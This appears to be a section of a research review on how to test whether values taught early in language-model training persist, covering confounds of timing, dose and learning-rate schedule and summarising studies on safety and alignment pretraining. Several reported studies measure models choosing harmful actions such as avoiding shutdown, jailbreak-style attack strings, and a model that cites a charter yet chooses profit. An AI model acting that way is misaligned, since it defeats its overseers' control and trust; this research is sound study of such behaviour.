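Suppose a researcher trains one model on 2,000 steps of text defending free speech, starting at step 10,000, and another on the same text starting at step 80,000. If the researcher tests both at step 100,000, the effect of the early text has had about 90,000 steps to fade and that of the late text about 20,000. Testing the early model at step 30,000 instead makes the intervals equal, but that model has then had less than a third as much training as the other had at its test.

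The effects below are invented. Each is the difference, in percentage points, between a model trained on the text and one that was not, with both tested at the same step.

| Text begins at step | Test at step | Steps since text began | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10 |

One explanation is that the text adds 12 points no matter when it appears, and the effect then fades by one point every 10,000 steps. Another is that the effect never fades, but is one point larger for every 10,000 steps the text is delayed and one point smaller for every 10,000 steps of total training, perhaps because models trained for longer give more noncommittal answers. The second explanation gives 12 + 1 − 10 = 3, 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and 12 + 1 − 3 = 10, so it fits the results equally well.

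Further tests wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. If the researcher continued the late run to step 170,000, both would predict an effect of 3. The starting step plus the interval always equals the step at testing, so the slopes for timing, interval and total training have a line of solutions that fit the data equally well, as the slopes for age, period and cohort do in surveys of people.

### What the experimenter can still find out

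Under both explanations, moving the text from step 10,000 to step 80,000 raises its effect at step 100,000 from 3 points to 10. This is the effect of moving the text while everything else stays the same, which is all a developer needs to know to decide where to put it. Comparing the models after equal intervals answers a different question, and here it shows no difference. A study should therefore state which comparison it made.

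The number of training steps, like the calendar year, is only a proxy for other causes. Winship and Harding could only measure such causes, but an experimenter can set them directly. If the text's effect fades because later training overwrites it, then lowering the learning rate after the text should slow the fading, even if the number of steps stays the same. The researcher can also change what the model reads after the text. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), for example, compares how well values added in midtraining survive post-training on helpfulness and on coding.

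Steps can also be a poor measure of elapsed time. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model trained to retrieve web pages, reports that the number of later steps alone did not predict forgetting. After seeing some examples only once, the model trained for about 5,900 more steps at very low learning rates, yet it remembered those examples as well as ones it saw later. The sum of the learning rates of the steps since exposure may be a better measure. A researcher should choose the measure before deciding that two intervals are equal.

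### Building the comparison

The experiment begins with a single checkpoint, saved at step 10,000, just before the text first appears in any run. The researcher makes three copies: one for the early text, one for the late text and one for neither. Each copy needs the saved weights and the optimiser's state, which holds the running averages of past adjustments that the training software uses to calculate the next one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes branching this way, without resetting the optimiser or raising the learning rate again from a low start.

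The early and late runs should use the same data in a different order. The simplest way is to swap two blocks, so that the early run trains on the value text at step 10,000 and ordinary text at step 80,000, and the late run does the reverse. By step 82,000 both have trained on the same material. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) similarly shuffled a selected set of texts and retrained on it, to check whether a benefit came from the order or only from the selection.

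Sorting a whole collection is more likely to introduce a confound than swapping two blocks. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges that ordering texts by difficulty also changes which sources the model reads at each stage, so its experiments cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of source.

Simple algebra shows why order can matter even when the total data are identical. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, considers one small training step on each of two texts, A and B. Reading A first leaves the model with slightly different weights from reading B first:

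weights after A then B − weights after B then A ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

η is the learning rate, g is the gradient (the direction in weight space that makes a text harder to predict, so training moves the other way), and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Training on A moves the weights, which changes the adjustment that B then produces. For a single pair of steps, the difference is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes the difference a quarter as large.

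Both runs also need the same dose. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding safety-related text at the start of a run of 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or after 20 or 60 percent of it. The intervention then continued to the end, so it covered 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training. As they note, models that started earlier also saw more of it. The design can help researchers choose when to start, but it cannot show whether starting early matters apart from the larger dose.

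If the value text always runs to the end of training and its total dose is fixed, a researcher can't change its concentration without also changing when it starts. Suppose the value text must make up a tenth of all training. It has to start 90 percent of the way through if the batches from then on contain nothing else, but 80 percent of the way through if half of each batch is ordinary text. A researcher can avoid this problem by moving a block of fixed length and concentration to different points in training.

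The run without the text should have ordinary text in its place, so that both runs have the same number of steps. A second comparison run would also be useful, with text on the same subject that does not promote the value. A model trained on thousands of articles defending free speech learns how people write about the subject, which could change its answers without giving it a consistent preference.

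*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this side effect can be. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of base training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in the original order but with some passages replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The new model also became better at predicting scientific papers it had never read, and this improvement was larger than the extra gain from reading a particular paper once.

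The researcher repeats everything with several random seeds. Asking one pair of models 10,000 questions measures those two models precisely but doesn't show how much another pair would differ by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten runs at each of five model sizes and finds training largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a tiny change to one of two identical copies sometimes made their next adjustments almost unrelated, even though both read the same batches. At another checkpoint, the same kind of change made a difference of less than 4 percent. Ideally, the researcher would therefore also branch from more than one checkpoint.

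Finally, the researcher tests every copy just after its text ends, again after equal intervals, and at the end of the run. The first test shows how much the model learned, and the later ones show how much remains. The researcher then gives all the copies identical post-training and tests them again to see whether the effect survives, because most models people use have been through post-training.

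### The cost of doing it properly

With three seeds, this design needs nine long runs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. Their error bars show variation across eight versions of the test prompt, which takes much less computation to measure than variation across training runs.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saved compute by putting ten experiments into one training run. Together, the experiments altered 1.8 percent of the run's data. A study of values could similarly put two unrelated values into each run, teaching the first early and the second late in one run and reversing the order in another. This works only if learning one value doesn't affect the other. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for such interactions that involves further training from a checkpoint,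 and found them negligible among their ten experiments. Values may be more likely to interact, since text about free speech could easily change answers about the right to protest.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, need only one run to study how well a model memorises particular passages. They record the steps at which the model trained on each passage and was tested on it. They then compare the improvement in its predictions of that passage with the change, over the same steps, in its predictions of passages it had not trained on. This assumes that both would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. The method doesn't transfer easily to values, because a text that changes a model's values may affect all its answers, leaving no unaffected answers from the same model for comparison.

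### Learning rates that change with position

A typical schedule raises the learning rate to a peak, holds it there and then lowers it towards zero. Moving a text from early to late in training therefore also moves it from a high learning rate to a low one.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 24 checkpoints showed that the model had lost most of what it gained from documents read early in training. The final checkpoint alone would have suggested that it had forgotten nothing, because it remembered early and late documents about equally well. The measure was how much better a model predicts a document after reading it. For early documents this gain peaked at 0.0843 and the model kept 21 percent of it, while for late documents it peaked at only 0.0217 and the model kept 82 percent. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018, because the falling learning rate had made the larger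 initial gain and the greater forgetting nearly cancel.

These figures probably understate the forgetting, because the first measurement came on average about 500 steps after the reading, when some of the effect had already gone. But measuring only the final checkpoint would have hidden the forgetting completely.

The learning-rate schedule can reverse a finding about timing. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs, mostly using mathematical text as the special material. Mixing this text in earlier gave better results on mathematics than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but worse results when the rate stayed constant. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) therefore argues that a study reporting an effect of order should also report its learning-rate schedule.

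Keeping the learning rate constant is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't treat all positions equally. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. As Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain, the final weights are then a weighted average of all the adjustments made during training. At a constant learning rate η, with shrinkage setting λ, an adjustment made k steps ago has kept this share of its original weight:

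share remaining = (1 − ηλ)^k

If η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the share at step 100,000 is about 17 percent for the late text, which ended 18,000 steps earlier, and less than 0.02 percent for the early text, which ended 88,000 steps earlier. So almost nothing of the early text's own adjustments would remain. The early text could still affect the final model by changing what the model learned from later text.

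*Straight to Zero* (2025) also finds that models trained at a constant learning rate fit the end of their training data too closely, so a test straight after the late text would exaggerate its lasting effect. Models also perform worse before the learning rate has been lowered. A researcher can address both problems by making a temporary copy of the model at each test point, lowering the copy's learning rate over the same number of steps each time on ordinary text, and testing it while the main run continues. If later tests used more steps, the intervals would become unequal again.

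Another option is to pause the main learning-rate schedule during the insertion, as *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) does, and give the inserted material its own optimiser. The material can then have the same learning rate wherever it appears in training. The learning rate for the ordinary text that follows still depends on when the insertion happens, so early material may face more overwriting per step than late material.

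### Repeated text and changes of method

Early and late blocks need the same number of repetitions, spaced in the same way, because repetition changes the amount of exposure. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the effect of reading a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

Stray copies elsewhere in the data are harder to control, because they add to the early dose and also reach the run that is supposed to have none. Banaei and colleagues searched the earlier training data for matching passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 documents from their experiment. That kind of search would miss most statements of a value, because people can express the same value in many different words. Researchers could instead use an invented issue, such as a dispute between two fictional towns, which would not appear in the ordinary data.

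The training objective must also stay the same. In pretraining, a model usually learns to predict every word of a document. In post-training, it may learn only from the replies in a conversation, or from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. If the early text consists of essays and the late text of conversations, a difference in their effects could come from the training method rather than the timing. The researcher should present the text as essays both times, or as conversations both times.

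### Tests that reach only surface answers

An experience may change a model even if its answers before and after are similar. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes copies of one model that differed only in their final stretch of pretraining. After the same fine-tuning (further training on example conversations), they behaved almost identically on the tests, but they diverged after the same further training on preferred replies. A researcher who stopped after the first tests would have concluded that the difference had disappeared.

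Relearning speed is another useful test. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. The models relearned the first language 14 percent faster than models that had never encountered it learned it. For values, a researcher could count how many training steps on the original text each copy needs to reach the same score.

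Tests can also miss a real effect when they compare models at different stages of training. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that easier test formats reveal an ability earlier in training. A model at step 30,000 may fail a questionnaire about free speech because it can't yet follow the questions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the training text had no effect. Measuring how likely the model is to continue a sentence one way or another is less demanding, so it allows a fairer comparison between earlier and later stages.

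### Why released models cannot settle the question

Comparing pretraining with post-training doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the stages also differ in size and method. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training, then on about 4 billion tokens of conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. If a value from pretraining outlasts post-training, it may be because the model learned it early, because pretraining used far more text, or because post-training works differently. Tice and colleagues gave every version identical post-training, which shows whether the effects of differences in the earlier text survive, but not whether that text would have mattered less if it had come later.

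The same difficulty affects comparisons between a developer's base model and its post-trained version. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such pairs and concludes that post-training modifies moral distinctions that pretraining already created. This may be true of those models, but the comparison cannot show that pretraining's advantage comes from being first.

Comparing released models adds more differences, because a newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, for longer, and with different post-training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compares OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and acknowledges that it cannot separate greater ability from changes in training, because outsiders cannot rerun a company's training with one part altered. Even the learning-rate schedule could matter, since *Pre-training LLM without Learning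 Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models perform better after fine-tuning when the learning rate is not lowered during pretraining.

Some researchers use a proxy for exposure when they cannot control a model's training data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies early exposure in an experiment and also analyzes a public model whose exposure was already fixed. For the public model, it uses how well the model predicted each text after pretraining to estimate how familiar the text was. The texts the model predicted well were also the ones it later forgot least. But a model may predict a text well because the text is easy, which may also make the text harder to forget.

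## What training experiments have found about values learned early

Each experiment below meets only some of three conditions: models are trained on the same value-forming text either early or late, they get equal amounts of it, and they are tested after equal intervals. Much of the disagreement between the results comes from the conditions the experiments leave out.

### Early results in favour of pretraining

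Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to stop models producing text that people object to, such as falsehoods and offensive comments. In their most effective method, the model learned during pretraining to predict each text given a score for how acceptable people would find it. This cut undesirable content up to tenfold and satisfied people's preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. As with other comparisons between pretraining and post-training, the advantage could come as easily from the amount of text as from its timing.

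*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to expect the effects of pretraining to last. It describes models as "elastic" because, under further training, they tend to keep what they learned in pretraining and forget what they learned in the smaller alignment stage that followed. The larger the dataset, the less further training changed what the model had learned from it. The paper therefore explains the persistence of pretraining by its size, and gives no reason to think a small dataset would last because it came first. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' cognitive biases to pretraining, but this may also be due to the amount of pretraining data rather than its order.

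*Safety Pretraining* (2025) put safety-related text into pretraining from the first step, including harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which a parent explains to a child why the subject is sensitive. According to Sam and colleagues, the models were much safer after fine-tuning on harmless material. Because the experiment never introduced the safety text later, it could not show whether introducing it early mattered.

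### Safety text that starts at different points

Sam and colleagues studied that question with models of 1.7 billion parameters, using the rewritten passages and example refusals from the earlier project. They introduced this text at 0, 20 or 60 percent of the way through training, and trained one model without it. Until they introduced it, they trained each model only on text that had passed a safety filter. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

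With the usual way of generating answers, the models that started reading the safety text at 20 or 60 percent were the safest both before and after post-training. After the mathematics, the one that started at 20 percent did best. The model that never read the safety text was the least safe before post-training.

The result reversed when the researchers generated answers with a method called SafeBeam. In some runs, they had inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of an answer and drops those that the tag is most likely to follow. With this method, starting at the beginning of training gave the safest models. But when the researchers attacked the models with strings of characters designed to make them comply, the later starts did better even with SafeBeam.

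Models that started training on safety text earlier were also trained on more of it. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Their results rule out the idea that more safety text is always better, but a moderate amount might work best regardless of timing. The SafeBeam results before the attacks did improve as the amount grew, so extra practice with the tag could explain them without any effect of timing. Recency explains neither pattern, because all three models trained on safety text received it until the end of training.

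The error bars on the safety results appear to come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they do not show how much the results would differ with a second pretraining run. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* cites this study as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin. Most of the SafeBeam results support that claim, but the others do not.

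### A large early dose and a small late one

Tice and colleagues generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on them at different stages:

| Model | In pretraining | In midtraining | In a short final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5 billion tokens | 500 million | None |
| Midtraining only | None | 500 million | None |
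| Final stage only | None | None | 500 million |

Each test question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on none of the documents chose the harmful action on 45 percent of questions about scenarios the documents covered. The model trained on them throughout chose it on 9 percent. On questions that no document covered, the rates were 40 and 6 percent, so the second model had learned more than particular answers.

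Before post-training, however, the two late models changed even more than the one that had read the documents throughout. The first two rows of the table differ only in the 5 billion tokens of early text, which seems to have slightly weakened the effect. We would expect the opposite if more text, or earlier text, simply had a larger effect. The result might be due to chance, since the researchers could afford only one training run per condition.

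The midtraining and final-stage models received equal doses of the documents, and the later dose had the larger effect before post-training. This may be because it was more recent or because it was more concentrated, since the documents made up about 1 percent of the midtraining text and half of the final-stage text. The learning rate may also matter, since midtraining began by raising it again.

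After identical post-training, the model that read the documents throughout chose the harmful action 13.2 percent of the time, against 15.2 percent for the final-stage model. This could be a lasting benefit of early text that the first test missed, but a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. The matter is unsettled. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained an existing model on documents about compassion, warns that text learned last may have an exaggerated effect, but also cites Tice and colleagues as evidence that late text is somewhat less effective. Their results fit the warning before post-training and the claim that late text is less effective only after it.

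Training a model throughout pretraining on documents about AI systems behaving badly raised its harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent. After post-training, though, that model chose harmful actions less often than one trained without such documents. Some models trained on them only late in pretraining remained worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it.

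### Equal doses of music

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* varied when models saw a set of texts while keeping the total amount the same, although the texts were about music, not values. The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text and showed each model a music collection exactly once. They mixed none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the collection into pretraining, and used the rest in a separate stage afterwards. Then they trained every model on chemistry and tested how well it still predicted text about music.

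Models that had read more music during pretraining predicted music worse right after the music stage, but better after the chemistry stage that followed. The researchers conclude that splitting the music between pretraining and the music stage is best for retention. Recency cannot explain the benefit of early reading, because the early music was further from the final test. Mixing might explain it, because the early music was scattered through web text while the late music came in a block. Another run that also scattered the late music through web text would help show whether the benefit comes from reading music early or from mixing it with other text.

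The paper supports its result with a simplified network made up of features, each with a strength. Some features are used for web text, music and chemistry, and others only for music. Training in this network can change only features that already have some strength. If pretraining contains no music, the music-only features start the music stage at zero and stay there, so the network has to learn music by altering the shared features. Training on chemistry then alters those features again.

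If a fraction α of the pretraining text is music, and a music-only feature has strength β in that text, the feature's effective strength in the mixture is αβ. The network learns the feature once αβ passes a threshold. With invented values of 20 for β and 0.5 for the threshold, music would need to make up only 2.5 percent of the text. Chemistry text doesn't use the feature, so later training on chemistry doesn't change it.

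In a real network, few features are likely to be at exactly zero, so a later stage can probably build new ones. The protection also depends on the content of later training. Training on chemistry leaves music features alone, but a later argument against free speech would probably affect the same features as an earlier argument for it.

### Which stage of post-training sets the answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. Throughout training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

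Supervised fine-tuning quickly replaced any stance left over from pretraining. When one small model was trained on a collection of real conversations, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. Training on a different collection instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both changes matched the training data, since 72 percent of the relevant examples in the first collection were neutral and 67 percent in the second were supportive. However, a model that has not yet learned to answer questions may have no clear stance to replace.

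Preference optimisation on two popular datasets usually changed models' values much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. Their figures are more mixed. On climate change, one preference method raised supportive answers by 27 points, more than the 15 points they treat as an effect of supervised fine-tuning.

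The researchers also found that the two answers in a typical pair differed more in style than in stance, so the pairs contained little information about values. When they built pairs with opposite stances, training with a method called DPO changed the model's answers substantially. The values learned in the first stage had lasted partly because the second stage did not contradict them.

### Reversing an opinion

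In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the opinions taught in both an early and a late stage of training. They took 200 survey questions that most Republicans and most Democrats answer differently. They fine-tuned separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on eleven mixtures of these answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, and then trained copies of each resulting model on each of the eleven mixtures.

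When both stages used supervised fine-tuning, the second stage determined the model's final political balance. Whatever a model had learned first, a second mixture with between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers brought it back to an even balance. A model trained on Democratic answers and then Republican ones would end up Republican, and reversing the order would reverse the result. If the two stages were equally long, both orders would give the model the same amount of each kind of answer, and the later answers would have more influence than the earlier ones.

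DPO seemed to show the opposite. A balanced second stage left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model returned to an even balance only when opposing answers made up a clear majority. DPO scores each change relative to the model at the start of the stage, so the result depends on what came immediately before.

A third method, GRPO, can preserve an early opinion for another reason. It samples several answers to each question and rewards the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are the same. With eight samples per question, a model that gives the Republican answer 99 percent of the time will produce identical answers to about 92 percent of the questions, compared with less than 1 percent for an evenly divided model. In some runs with GRPO, no mixture of opinions restored the balance, because the later training gave the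 model too little contrary experience.

Liu and colleagues also looked for hidden traces of the first stage. They pushed models away from their current opinions, either with an instruction in the prompt to give the other party's answer, or with further fine-tuning on the other party's answers. These are the results for models that ended up Democratic:

| Opinion after the first stage | Answers reversed by the instruction, after two stages | Answers reversed by fine-tuning, after two stages | Answers reversed by fine-tuning, after three stages |
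|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | 14% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | 2% | 37% | 83% |

The models in the bottom row were the slowest to give Republican answers when told to, though they should have been the quickest if they had kept a hidden Republican opinion from early training. Perhaps one-sided training of either kind teaches a model to answer firmly, while balanced training gives it contradictory answers to the same question.

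The fine-tuning results look more like a trace of early learning, especially after three stages, but the evidence is weaker for models that ended up Republican. Among these models, after two stages, further fine-tuning reversed 35 percent of answers for those that began as Democratic and 36 percent for those that began as neutral. After three stages, it reversed 62 percent and 44 percent, respectively.

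### When a few later examples win

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether a large amount of midtraining could withstand a small amount of contrary fine-tuning. They invented a job in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

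In tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if it had read about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter figure fell to 13 percent and the profit figure to 46 percent.

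Fewer than 100,000 later tokens outweighed 190 million earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the larger dataset has more influence. The later examples had the advantages of being recent, having the same form as the test, and being the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished one motive from the other. The experiment shows that a value from midtraining can be fragile, but not that it was fragile because it came first, since the researchers never reversed the order.

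Later training can weaken a value even when the training text doesn't contradict it. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that a model's compassion towards animals, learned in midtraining, declined more after training on helpful answers than after training on code.

### Lasting knowledge and lasting preferences

Several of these experiments suggest that early text teaches a model knowledge more reliably than preferences. In conversation, Baines and colleagues' charter models endorsed the charter about equally often with or without the 164 contrary examples. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on a different model, it sometimes quoted the charter while working out its answer and then chose profit anyway. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, an earlier start made it easier to tell safe from harmful text from the model's internal activity, even where it did not make the answers safer.

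*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 37 checkpoints in its first 36,000 training steps. The model's representations of six kinds of moral concern took shape within the first 5,000 steps and changed only gradually afterwards, while its accuracy kept rising. But a model can distinguish fairness from loyalty without favouring either. Because the study followed a single training run, with the text in its original order, it cannot show that the early text had more influence than the same text would have had later.

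*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity encodes how recently it trained on a piece of information, and that a weighted sum of that activity is enough to recover this. Such an encoding would show that the order of training affects the model's internal activity, but not that earlier material has a stronger influence on its answers.

The main experiments made these comparisons:

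| Study | What the researchers varied | What they held fixed | Runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | When safety text began | Total training and later stages | Four start times, with and without warning tags | Timing and amount together |
| Tice and colleagues | The stages that contained the documents | Post-training | One per condition | Timing and amount together, except between the two late models |
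| *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* | How much of the music came early | Total music and later chemistry | Five divisions for each of three collection sizes | Timing, combined with mixing |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and preference method | The test questions | Four starting models, two fine-tuning collections | Persistence through the next stage |
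| Liu and colleagues | Opinions in the first and last stages | The survey questions | 121 combinations per sequence of methods | Order and persistence |
| Baines and colleagues | Amount and content of midtraining, and the contrary examples | The instruction training in between | Three kinds of midtraining on three starting models | Amount and persistence |

### From models to people

A training experiment can show that a certain process is enough to make early learning last. The music models had no childhood and no maturing brain, yet early reading helped them retain what they learned. This is evidence against the claim that early learning can last only because the brain matures. But people might keep their values for entirely different reasons, so such an experiment doesn't show that the same process makes values last in people.

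The second round of supervised fine-tuning in the study by Liu and colleagues shows that being learned first is not enough to make an opinion last in every learner. People may not lose their first opinions as easily, since they may have protections that a model lacks, such as loyalty to their family.

"Early" also means different things for models and children. A model's training usually starts with a broad sample of what adults have written, whereas a child starts with the speech and behaviour of a few familiar people. Midtraining is even less like childhood, because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text by then. Only the first three experiments in the table changed the pretraining data.

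The largest difference between these experiments and human lives may be that people choose much of their later experience, as the Bennington women chose their husbands and friends. In most of the experiments, the researchers decided what each model read next. Suppose an early experience raises people's scores on some value by ten points, and a tenth of the remaining gain fades each year if they meet a balanced range of views. After 20 years, 1.2 points are left. If like-minded friends and reading restore four-fifths of each year's loss, 6.7 points are left. The underlying rate of forgetting is the same in both cases, so a model trained on fixed text could lose a value that a person with the same memory would keep.

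GRPO comes closer to the human case, because the model's current opinions affect which answers it learns from. Researchers could test the effect of choice more directly by letting some copies of a model choose articles for their next stage of training and giving other copies the same number of articles at random. If the early value lasted longer only in the copies that chose, the choice of articles would be enough to make it last. Researchers would still need evidence from humans to show that people's choice of surroundings has the same effect.

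The measures are also narrow. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions could be reversed using reworded versions of questions in the training data, so remembering an answer counted as holding a value. The opinions did spread to questions outside the training data, but less strongly. The choice of test can also change the conclusion. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the charter's influence seemed to last when the models were asked about it, but seemed mostly gone when they chose crews. Most panel studies of people rely on asking them about their values.

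Models are also not fully independent evidence about people, because they learn from what people write. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about how AI systems behave changes how a model behaves. If many texts describe characters who keep the convictions of their youth, a model might give consistent answers because it imitates those characters. The resemblance to people would then come from the text, and would not be evidence that models and people retain values in the same way.
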